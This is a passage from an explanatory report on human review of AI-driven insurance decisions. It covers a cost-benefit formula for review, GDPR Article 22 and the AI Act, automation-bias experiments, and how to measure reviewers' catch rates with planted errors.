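| M | Loss from a spoiled decision | €2,000 |

Without review, the expected loss per case is p × L. With review, the errors that the reviewer misses still cost (1 − d) × p × L. The insurer also pays c for the review, and the reviewer's own mistakes cost (1 − p) × f × M. Review is worthwhile if the total with review is lower than the loss without it, which simplifies to:

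**d × p × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M**

The left side is the expected loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of the review. In the example, a review costs €40 + (0.96 × 0.01 × €2,000) = €59.20. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.04 × €5,000 = €120, so each review gains €60.80. A reviewer who catches 15% prevents only €30, so each review loses €29.20. The break-even catch rate is just under 30%. An insurer that has never measured d cannot tell whether its reviews are worth their cost. A later section covers how to measure it.

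Referral rules can make even a weak reviewer worthwhile by selecting cases where the machine is more likely to be wrong (a higher p) or where an error would cause a larger loss (a higher L). If the machine is wrong in 10% of the selected cases, the reviewer who catches 15% of errors prevents €75 in losses at a cost of €58.

Choosing the right cases to check can save a lot of money. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main US food benefit programme. One approach reviewed whole categories of risky cases, and another combined such reviews with checks of specific errors flagged by AI. Where both approaches met the accuracy target, reviewing categories alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined approach if checking a flag took 2.5 minutes, and 4.2 times as much if it took 10 minutes. Insurance files differ from benefit files,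 but an insurer could similarly reduce c by directing a handler to the doubtful item on an invoice.

The formula also shows when to stop reviewing. In the example, with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, review breaks even at an error rate of about 2%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends roughly 3/q audits without an error before concluding that a task needs no review, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. At 2%, that is about 150 error-free files. They should be sampled at random from the same kind of task, since 150 error-free windscreen claims would not show how often errors occur in flood damage claims.

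### What the formula leaves out

The result depends on whose losses the insurer counts. When an error by the image model leaves a driver underpaid, the insurer keeps the difference. An insurer that counted only its own money would enter a negative L and, following the formula, would never check for underpayments. L should therefore include customers' losses, even though some are hard to price, such as a family's loss of its home after an insurer wrongly refused life cover.

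Legal rights also override the calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats the law as a constraint that applies regardless of what review costs. It gives the example of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. If the law entitles a customer to human review, the insurer must provide it even if the review would cost €59.20 and save only €30.

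The formula also treats each error as separate, but a machine can repeat the same error until someone notices. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review because a vendor's web page misled it. In their model, the cost per action is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions without review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread.

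With β at 1.5, the cheapest arrangement leaves 78% of actions unreviewed if h is about 30% of the cost of a review, but only 8% if h is 80% of that cost. If h exceeds the cost of a review, a person should review everything. The authors acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters. The model also assumes that review removes all the harm (d = 100%), so it overstates the value of review. Its point about repetition is still sound and favours checking some cases early and often, even where a single review isn't worth the money under the simple formula.

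### How too many referrals weaken review

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that the number of cases sent to reviewers, multiplied by the time each one needs, cannot exceed the time available. A cautious insurer that refers every doubtful case may send more than its reviewers have time for. Reviewers then either leave some cases unread or spend less time on each, and they catch fewer errors.

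Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito focuses mainly on institutions that must accept submissions from anyone, so their workload can grow without limit. An insurer has more control over its workload because its claims come from its own customers, although a hailstorm can still produce a month's worth of motor claims in an afternoon.

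Suppose the €40 review in the example takes 40 minutes. Ten reviewers with six hours each can handle 90 cases a day, and at d = 60% their work saves about €5,470 a day after costs. The insurer then tightens its rules and refers 180 cases a day without hiring anyone, so each review takes 20 minutes and costs €20. If d falls to 15%, the daily saving becomes a loss of about €1,660. The extra referrals are worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least about 35% of errors in half the time, assuming the added cases are as likely to be wrong as the original ones. The true threshold is probably higher, because a sensible insurer refers the most doubtful cases first.

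Trust in the machine can shorten reviews as well. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which the reviewer was also an AI model. When the reviewer overrated the system that drafted the documents, it checked less, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none otherwise. Checking less saved 21 minutes per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs. People may behave differently, but a handler who has approved 200 correct estimates in a row has an obvious reason to read the next one faster.

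An insurer can watch for rushed reviews by tracking the median time per review alongside the number of referrals. If the time falls as the queue grows, it can add reviewers or raise the thresholds of the rules that find the fewest errors. It should decide which to do before a hailstorm brings a surge of claims, because a manager with 3,000 open files will be tempted to relax whichever rule refers the most cases, and that rule may be the one protecting customers from wrong refusals.

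## What makes a human review count

A human review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different decision. Each of the main legal regimes tests for only some of these conditions.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing to pay a claim has a legal effect because it concerns the customer's rights under a contract. An applicant refused life insurance has no contract yet, but the refusal resembles the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which the GDPR's preamble gives as an example of a significant effect. A 3% higher premium probably doesn't affect the customer enough to be covered.

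Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a decision outside Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities that require human involvement to be more than "a token review". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so the insurer needs a legal ground before the system decides, whether or not the customer objects.

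There are three such grounds: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. If the insurer relies on contract or consent, the customer has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which insurers can use in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

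Article 22 covers favorable decisions as well as adverse ones. When a system automatically accepts a life insurance application, it creates a contract, which is a legal effect, and it uses health data to do so. An insurer that automates approvals but leaves refusals to people therefore still seems to need explicit consent, or a public-interest ground, for the approvals. Article 22 doesn't cover a decision that a person has properly reviewed, so, oddly, the applicant has no right under that article to contest it.

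In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, and Uber has appealed. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud, and the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed such decisions first. An insurer whose fraud score automatically freezes a payment or cancels a policy is in a similar position. But the case shows little about how thorough a review must be, because, as Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes, software deactivated the accounts without any human review.

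### When a vendor's score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 to some score suppliers in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

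The ruling concerned credit, but the reasoning fits an insurance vendor that calculates scores from its own data. Suppose the fraud score in the motor example comes from a company that runs a database shared by several insurers. If claims handlers refuse nearly everyone with a score above 90, the vendor is probably making Article 22 decisions and needs a legal ground of its own. The contract ground is uncertain because the driver's contract is with the insurer. However, Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller" (an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data), which might be wide enough to cover a contract with the insurer.

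A vendor that only runs a model on the insurer's instructions is instead a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, and the decision belongs to the insurer. Many vendors do some of both, for example by running the insurer's model but adding data from their own files.

SCHUFA does not excuse an insurer whose handler merely confirms the vendor's score. The insurer's refusal is still a solely automated decision, and both companies may be in breach. The vendor's legal duties depend on how carefully its clients' employees read their files, which it cannot see, so it has good reason to ask insurers how often they depart from its scores.

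The vendor may also have to explain how it reached its result, because the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that supplying a complex formula is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret cannot just refuse to answer and must take the claim to the competent authority or court. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

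### Amendments that have not passed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states resisted the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presidency note of 17 April, keeps the prohibition but clarifies in the preamble that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help motor insurers, which now risk having an automated decision ruled unnecessary because a claims handler could have made it. It would do little for life insurance, because the contract ground alone is not enough where the system uses health data.

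The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, had described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force as of early December 2026.

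### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a life underwriting score, these duties start in December 2027.

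Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and research traces it to individual, motivational and organisational factors as well as to design. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty concerning it, and that duty covers only awareness. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot change the insurer's target of 60 files a day or persuade a manager to stop questioning every override. The insurer has to make those changes, and the wording of Article 26(2) on competence, authority and support gives a supervisor some basis for insisting on them.

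A system can also meet Article 14 while its reviews fail under the GDPR, because an override button lets a reviewer reject the system's output but doesn't show that she read the file.

### The UK test

The United Kingdom reversed the EU's default on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter rule still applies to health and other special category data. A UK insurer may therefore let a system refuse a theft claim with these safeguards, but a life insurer will usually need explicit consent or meaningful human review.

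The Act also writes the test for human involvement into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as an underwriting score does. The involvement must be "in the taking of the decision", which seems to exclude a manager who approved the model beforehand and an auditor who samples its decisions afterwards.

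The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote more concrete guidance on AI under the old law. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, consider the other available information, and have the authority and competence to override the recommendation. The EU authorities take a similar position, so an insurer operating in both markets can reasonably use one review procedure, though fewer decisions will require it in the UK.

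### What EIOPA adds

EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, expects insurers to have written escalation procedures and to train employees for their roles, so that human oversight is effective. It also expects the staff who oversee an AI system to help identify and reduce bias. If a customer asks, the insurer should explain in simple, non-technical language how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them. Where relevant, the insurer should also tell intermediaries when it has based a decision on an AI system, because a broker may have to explain the result to the client.

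EIOPA says almost nothing about how to conduct an individual review. Its opinion does not cover what the reviewer should see, how long she should take, whether she may override the system alone or what she should record. For redress, EIOPA considers an insurer's existing complaints procedure normally sufficient. Such limited guidance is understandable in an opinion that covers everything from chatbots to reserving, but an insurer could follow it whether it spends 40 minutes or 40 seconds reviewing each refusal.

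### A procedure for one file

The working rules below apply the tests to a refusal of life cover. No regulator prescribes them in this form.

| Part of the review | Rule |
|---|---|
| First screen | The underwriter sees the application and medical evidence, without the score or recommendation |
| Provisional view | She records whether she would accept, change the terms, refuse or ask for more information |
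| Second screen | She sees the recommendation, the main factors behind it and the source of each factor |
| Source check | She opens the original document for any fact that could change the result, including facts from a vendor |
| Time | She has no maximum time per file, and a manager looks into reviews that are too short for anyone to have read the evidence |
| Authority | She may override the system alone, within her normal underwriting limit |
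| Record | She names the facts that decided the case and explains any change from her provisional view |
| Letter | The customer learns the main reasons, the part the AI system played, the source of the data and how to correct or contest it |
| Appeal | A different underwriter with power to change the decision reads the evidence and the customer's comments before the first decision |

The order of the screens is probably the most contentious rule. Hiding the score slows the review and deprives the underwriter of some of the system's help, but it lets the insurer record what she thought before the system could influence her, which is hard to reconstruct later. As a compromise, the system could point to relevant pages without revealing its conclusion. The insurer could also reserve the full procedure for refusals and large price increases.

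The reviewer should check the original source because a model's summary can repeat the model's mistake. If a vendor's file lists a heart condition, reading the same entry on a second screen confirms only that the vendor supplied it. To confirm the condition, the underwriter needs the doctor's report or an answer from the applicant. She does not have to check the applicant's postcode if it made no difference to the decision.

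None of the legal tests sets a minimum review time. An insurer can estimate how long a review realistically takes by timing experienced underwriters on files that show no automated recommendation. At one minute a page, 30 pages of medical evidence take half an hour to read, so a 70-second review cannot have included them. Reviewers could easily get around a fixed minimum by leaving the file open, so it is better to treat short reviews as a reason to look at the file.

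An insurer can easily undermine an underwriter's authority to overrule the model without meaning to. To control costs, many insurers would ask for a manager's signature when an underwriter departs from the model. Disagreeing already takes longer than agreeing, and the signature adds to the delay, so a busy underwriter will agree with the model in doubtful cases. If a case is large enough to need a second signature, the insurer should require it whichever way she decides.

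The refusal letter has to satisfy several rules. EIOPA expects an explanation only on request, and its opinion does not cover life underwriting. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain harmful decisions. Including the explanation in every refusal is simpler than waiting for a request from someone who may not know that a model was involved.

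The appeal rule goes further than the GDPR, which requires human intervention but not a second person. Someone who has already refused an application has a reason to defend that decision. An ordinary complaints team isn't a good substitute if it can only check whether staff followed the process and can't offer cover.

### One application, reviewed twice

The 45-year-old woman who wants cover for her mortgage discloses that she takes propranolol, which doctors prescribe for some heart conditions but also to prevent migraine. The vendor's data contains the prescription without the diagnosis, and the model treats it as a sign of heart disease. Combined with her father's heart attack at 58, this leads the model to recommend refusing her cover. Her doctor wrote on page 14 of the medical report that she takes the drug for migraine and that her heart tests were normal.

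At the first insurer, the underwriter opens the file and sees a red banner recommending refusal, with the score and the main reasons, "cardiac medication" and "family history", beneath it. Both reasons look plausible, and the application form mentions propranolol. The underwriter has 41 more files to finish that day and would need his manager's approval to override the recommendation. After 70 seconds he clicks "confirm" and chooses "agree with model" from a menu. The letter tells the woman that the insurer's underwriting team has carefully considered her application. When she complains, a colleague opens the same screen, sees that both the model and an underwriter chose refusal, and upholds the decision.

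That refusal is solely automated under Article 22, although two employees handled the file. If the woman never gave explicit consent to an automated decision and no public-interest ground applies, the insurer has broken the law. The letter's sentence about careful consideration makes the insurer's position worse.

At the second insurer, the underwriter starts with the application and the doctor's report. She notices the propranolol and finds the reason for it on page 14 of the report. She provisionally decides to accept the application with a small price increase for the family history. Then she sees the model's recommendation to refuse and traces "cardiac medication" to the vendor's prescription data, which doesn't include a diagnosis. She overrides the model and writes: "Propranolol is for migraine (doctor's report, p. 14); heart tests normal." The review takes 40 minutes. She also reports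 the error to the person responsible for the model, because it could affect every applicant who takes the drug for migraine.

A meaningful review can also end in refusal. If page 14 had described serious heart disease, the underwriter might have agreed with the model, and her note would have cited the diagnosis. The woman would have received a letter naming the condition, the doctor's report and the model's role. If she appealed with a newer report from a cardiologist, a second underwriter would read that report first and could offer cover without asking the colleague who refused it.

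### The reviewer who always agrees

Suppose an underwriter has reviewed 200 recommended refusals and agreed with all of them. She may have approved them without properly checking, or the model may have been right each time.

If a reviewer upholds all 200 of the refusals she checks, what that shows about her work depends partly on how often the model is wrong. If 4% of its refusals are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 200 files contain no error is 0.96^200, or about 0.03%, so she has almost certainly missed something. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is about 37%, and a perfect reviewer could easily have the same record. A rule that reviewers must override a minimum share of cases would therefore be a mistake, because it would push good reviewers to overturn correct decisions.

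Often nobody knows the error rate. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove in law because many decisions have no clear correct answer to compare them with. This problem is severe in life underwriting. The insurer rarely learns what happened to the people it refused, and even if one of them lives to 90, the refusal may still have been correct at the time.

An insurer can test whether its reviewers depend on the model's score by giving 100 files that the model would refuse to underwriters who cannot see the score. Suppose underwriters who see the score refuse 99 of every 100 such files. If those working without it refuse 97, underwriters are mostly reaching the same conclusions as the model from the same evidence. If they refuse only 75, the score is changing about 24 decisions in every 100. Some of those changes may be improvements, but the insurer would struggle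 to argue that its underwriters do not rely heavily on the score.

The distinction between relying on a score and independently agreeing with it matters under SCHUFA, because a poor score would lead to refusal almost every time in either case. The Court's phrase concerns reliance, which suggests that independent agreement should be treated differently. But the Court did not explain how to tell the two apart, and an insurer whose only evidence was a 99% agreement rate would be asking a judge to take its underwriters' independence on trust. Provisional views that underwriters recorded before seeing the score would be much better evidence.

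If the model is so reliable that review almost never changes the result, the insurer can instead ask applicants for explicit consent to an automated decision, offer a human underwriter to anyone who does not consent, and give a full review to anyone who contests the result. Consent has to be freely given, so choosing the human underwriter cannot mean a higher price or a three-month wait. This approach would protect applicants less than a careful review of every refusal, but it would be more honest than a 70-second review and would give underwriters time to read the files of the people who object.

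## How often human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An insurer that gives its reviewers time, evidence and authority may still not know how many of the machine's errors they catch, because in ordinary work nobody identifies the wrong outputs in advance. Researchers running an experiment can count the errors people miss because they mark the wrong outputs beforehand.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

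The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they liked AI. The full results, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues published in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), are more mixed than this summary.

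The researchers recruited people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same material. They scored the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

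People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as emissions. Similarly, an insurance reviewer might usually notice a mistyped invoice total but miss a misapplied policy exclusion.

Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

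Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but this did little harm to their accuracy because four of the test's seven suggestions were wrong. The result is therefore not a good reason for an insurer to hire sceptics. If only 4% of a model's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches ten percentage points more of the errors but wrongly overrides five points more of the correct outputs will find 4 extra errors and spoil 48 extra decisions in 1,000 files.

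The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how many errors people missed but not how many of those were due to automation bias rather than the difficulty of the table.

### Experts doing their own work

Most people in such studies are not experts. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. They report that nine found automation bias and four did not, though one study appears twice in the list of nine. Five of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none.

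Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that crowd workers have little reason to check carefully. The emissions experiment offers slight evidence against this, because a bonus failed to help, but the bonus was small, at £0.75 for one person in ten. Experts may also do better because they know what a wrong answer looks like.

Two other patterns in the survey are less reassuring for insurers. People tend to rely on AI more when making predictions, as in life underwriting, than when checking present facts, which is mostly what a repair estimate involves. They also rely on AI most when the evidence is mixed, and those are the cases that a sensible referral rule sends to a human.

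Training or selection may reduce the bias without making people better at using the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and cadets seemed no less likely than the public to reject correct advice. The experiment could not test errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a claims handler pays a fraudulent claim that the fraud model scored as safe.

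### Bankers, recruiters and a biased adviser

The closest of these experiments to underwriting comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each chose between two applicants for a loan or a job, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, and each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

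One group decided without a model, a second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of model they had, and warned the third that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help much. Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italian applicants.

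Participants in this experiment ignored much of the machine's good advice and still absorbed the bias. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. An insurer would probably welcome such frequent disagreement as a sign of its underwriters' independence, but it doesn't show that they are free of the model's bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

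In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

None of these experiments tested claims handlers or underwriters, so none gives a catch rate that an insurer could use in its own calculations. Bankers lending small sums in an online game are reasonable substitutes for underwriters in some respects, but they had no medical reports to read, no colleagues and no queue of cases.

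### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed systems seem safe. He wrote about public bodies, but most of the argument also applies to insurers.

Green examined 41 policy documents, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion. These policies are based on the assumption that algorithms make errors and that a person will deal with them. Insurance supervisors make a similar assumption when they allow human oversight to compensate for a model that nobody can explain, though they treat oversight as one of several measures.

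Green then argues that people cannot do what the rules expect, because they follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. He reads the great majority of studies as supporting this. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, because operators in some studies did identify the system's errors and research has begun to show what helps them do so. The weaker bias among experts supports this reply, while the Joint Research Centre's results support Green. Even an unreliable reviewer, such as one who catches only half the errors, may still prevent a lot of harm.

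Green also argues that if reviewers miss many errors and everyone believes otherwise, organisations will adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected. None of the experiments above tests this claim about institutions, but it is plausible. An insurer does what Green describes if it lowers a model's risk grade because a handler checks the output, without ever testing how well the handler catches errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. They propose judging oversight by how far it reduces harm and no longer relying on a single reviewer. Specialists would watch results over days or weeks and could retrain the model, while compliance staff would enforce legal and contractual duties.

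Green's last premise is that when something goes wrong, the organisation and its vendor can blame the employee who approved the output, although they chose and designed the system. An insurer can less easily shift blame this way when dealing with outsiders, because it remains legally responsible whoever made the mistake, but the employee can still be blamed inside the company. Sterz and colleagues offer a fair test for such cases. They say a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to change the result, knows enough to recognise the risk, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to prevent the harm. They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible. A handler who cannot see the records behind a fraud score lacks the necessary knowledge, so the blame for a wrong score belongs with whoever gave her that job.

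Green concludes that before an organisation uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed human oversight. He would then submit this justification to public review. That step suits a welfare agency better than a private company, but an insurance supervisor could ask for the same evidence. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) likewise recommended using human overseers only where they have been proven effective for the given case.

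Green's argument is most damaging to an insurer that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch, and much weaker against one that knows they catch 45% and has planned for the other 55%.

### Two teams with the same override rate

The easiest figure for insurers to produce is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the machine. It provides very little information by itself. In the example below, two teams each review 5,000 outputs. The insurer has planted 200 errors among them and checked that the other 4,800 are correct.

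| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 90 of 200 (45%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Planted errors missed | 110 | 30 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 96 of 4,800 (2.0%) | 16 of 4,800 (0.3%) |
| Total overrides | 186 | 186 |
| Override rate | 3.72% | 3.72% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 48% | 91% |

Team A lets through almost four times as many errors as Team B, and about half of Team A's overrides turn a correct decision into a wrong one. A manager who looked only at the override rate would not see this difference. With the example values used earlier to weigh the cost of a review, each review by Team A gains about €12, compared with about €124 for Team B.

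The reason is that an override rate mixes two quantities. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override, then:

**override rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)**

Even an insurer that knows p, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, can't tell from the override rate alone what share of errors its reviewers catch, because the rate also depends on how often they override correct outputs. If p is 4%, an override rate of 3.72% could come from a team that catches no errors and overrides about 3.9% of correct outputs, or from one that catches 93% of errors and overrides no correct outputs.

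The override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can be catching. If 4% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override only 1% of outputs, they cannot be catching more than a quarter of the errors. A sudden change in the rate is also worth investigating, as is a large gap between reviewers who handle similar files. A rise from 3% to 9% might mean that the model has got worse, that reviewers have stopped trusting it, or that a new manager has told them to appear more active. The insurer has to read the files to find out which explanation is right.

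### How to plant the errors

Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. Beck and colleagues based their planted errors on mistakes from earlier work, and an insurer can draw on complaints, appeals and audits. Catch rates varied from 82% to 31% by type of error, so the insurer should report a separate rate for each type. Otherwise a team could score well on a test full of typing errors and still miss nearly every exclusion the model misread.

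Some of the planted errors should be silent, such as a suspicious claim with a low fraud score or a medical report from which the model failed to extract a diagnosis. They should also include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If every planted error is a wrong refusal, reviewers can pass the test by approving more claims.

Testing reviewers with planted errors requires a known right answer, which life underwriting often lacks. Planting errors of fact partly avoids this problem. For example, the insurer can take a closed file in which the doctor states that the applicant has never smoked, and change the summary to say that she smokes. This tests whether the reviewer reads the evidence, but not whether the reviewer weighs it well. To test judgement, the insurer could ask several senior underwriters to decide each file without seeing the machine's score, and use only the files on which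 they agree.

Measuring a team's catch rate requires a large enough sample of planted errors. If a team catches 90 of 200, its true catch rate probably lies between about 38% and 52%. If it catches 9 of 20, the range is roughly 26% to 66%, which is too wide to tell a poor team from a decent one. A small insurer can spread 200 planted errors over a year. It should keep them to a small share of the work, because people who expect an error in every other file will read more carefully than usual.

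To protect customers, the system must remove every planted file before a letter goes out or a payment changes, and someone should test beforehand that the removal works. A senior reviewer should also check each override that looks wrong before anyone counts it against the reviewer who made it, since that reviewer may have found a real error that nobody planted.

Reviewers should know that they are being tested, but not which files are tests. They should also get their results, which would address the professionals' complaint that they never learned whether they were right. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Those standards could also have deployers measure catch rates.

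### What improves the catch rate

The best-supported method is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which showing the recommendation first increased reliance on it, while letting people form their own view first led to more accurate decisions. The method takes more time and may make reviewers less willing to change their minds. The cadets and the public also answered before they saw the advice, and their most common mistake was to reject it when it was right. That experiment did not vary the order, so it does not show whether answering first made people more resistant to the advice. An insurer trying this method should measure how often reviewers wrongly override the machine as well as how often they miss its errors.

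Reasonable evidence supports limiting reviewers' workload, but it does not show how many files a day is too many. Ziadeh and Knoche found that people depend more on AI as the amount of information grows, and that overloaded users either follow the system or stop using it. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people stuck more closely to the AI's answer when they had less time. In Beck and colleagues' own data, people who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct suggestions. Participants averaged 55 seconds on a single table whether they got it right or wrong. An insurer could find its own limit by planting the same kinds of errors in weeks with 30 files a day and weeks with 60, then comparing the share that reviewers catch.

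Many policies recommend explanations, but explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch errors. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested crowd workers who supervised drones that explained their actions. The workers understood 62.5% of the mission's status when the drones had decided correctly and 23% when the drones had decided wrongly. The researchers concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse, although those figures compare right and wrong decisions, not screens with and without explanations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman, yet the bias still affected decisions. Explanations seem to work better when they lead people to something they can check. For an insurer, that means a link to the relevant page of the doctor's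 report is more useful than a bar chart of the model's five main factors.

A more promising design limits the answers a reviewer can choose from. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a short list of answers, with a preset probability that the list contains the right one. A person picks from the list unless it has only one answer, in which case the system proceeds alone. On some tasks, this gave more accurate results than letting people choose freely. It might suit a decision with a few fixed outcomes, such as which of six price bands an applicant belongs in.

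An insurer could train reviewers on decisions known to be wrong, but Sterz and colleagues report that training overseers has had inconsistent benefits. The insurer could test the training by giving it to half of a team and comparing how many planted errors each half catches three months later.

None of these studies tested a second reader, so the benefit of adding one has to be estimated. Suppose half of a model's errors are simple, with the 82% catch rate from the emissions experiment, and half are conceptual, with the 31% rate. One reader would catch about 57% of all errors, and two working separately would catch about 75%. The second reader would raise the total to 81% if the errors the first one missed were no harder than the rest, but most of them are conceptual. If either reader can override the machine, the two will also change nearly twice as many correct decisions to wrong ones as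 a single reader would.

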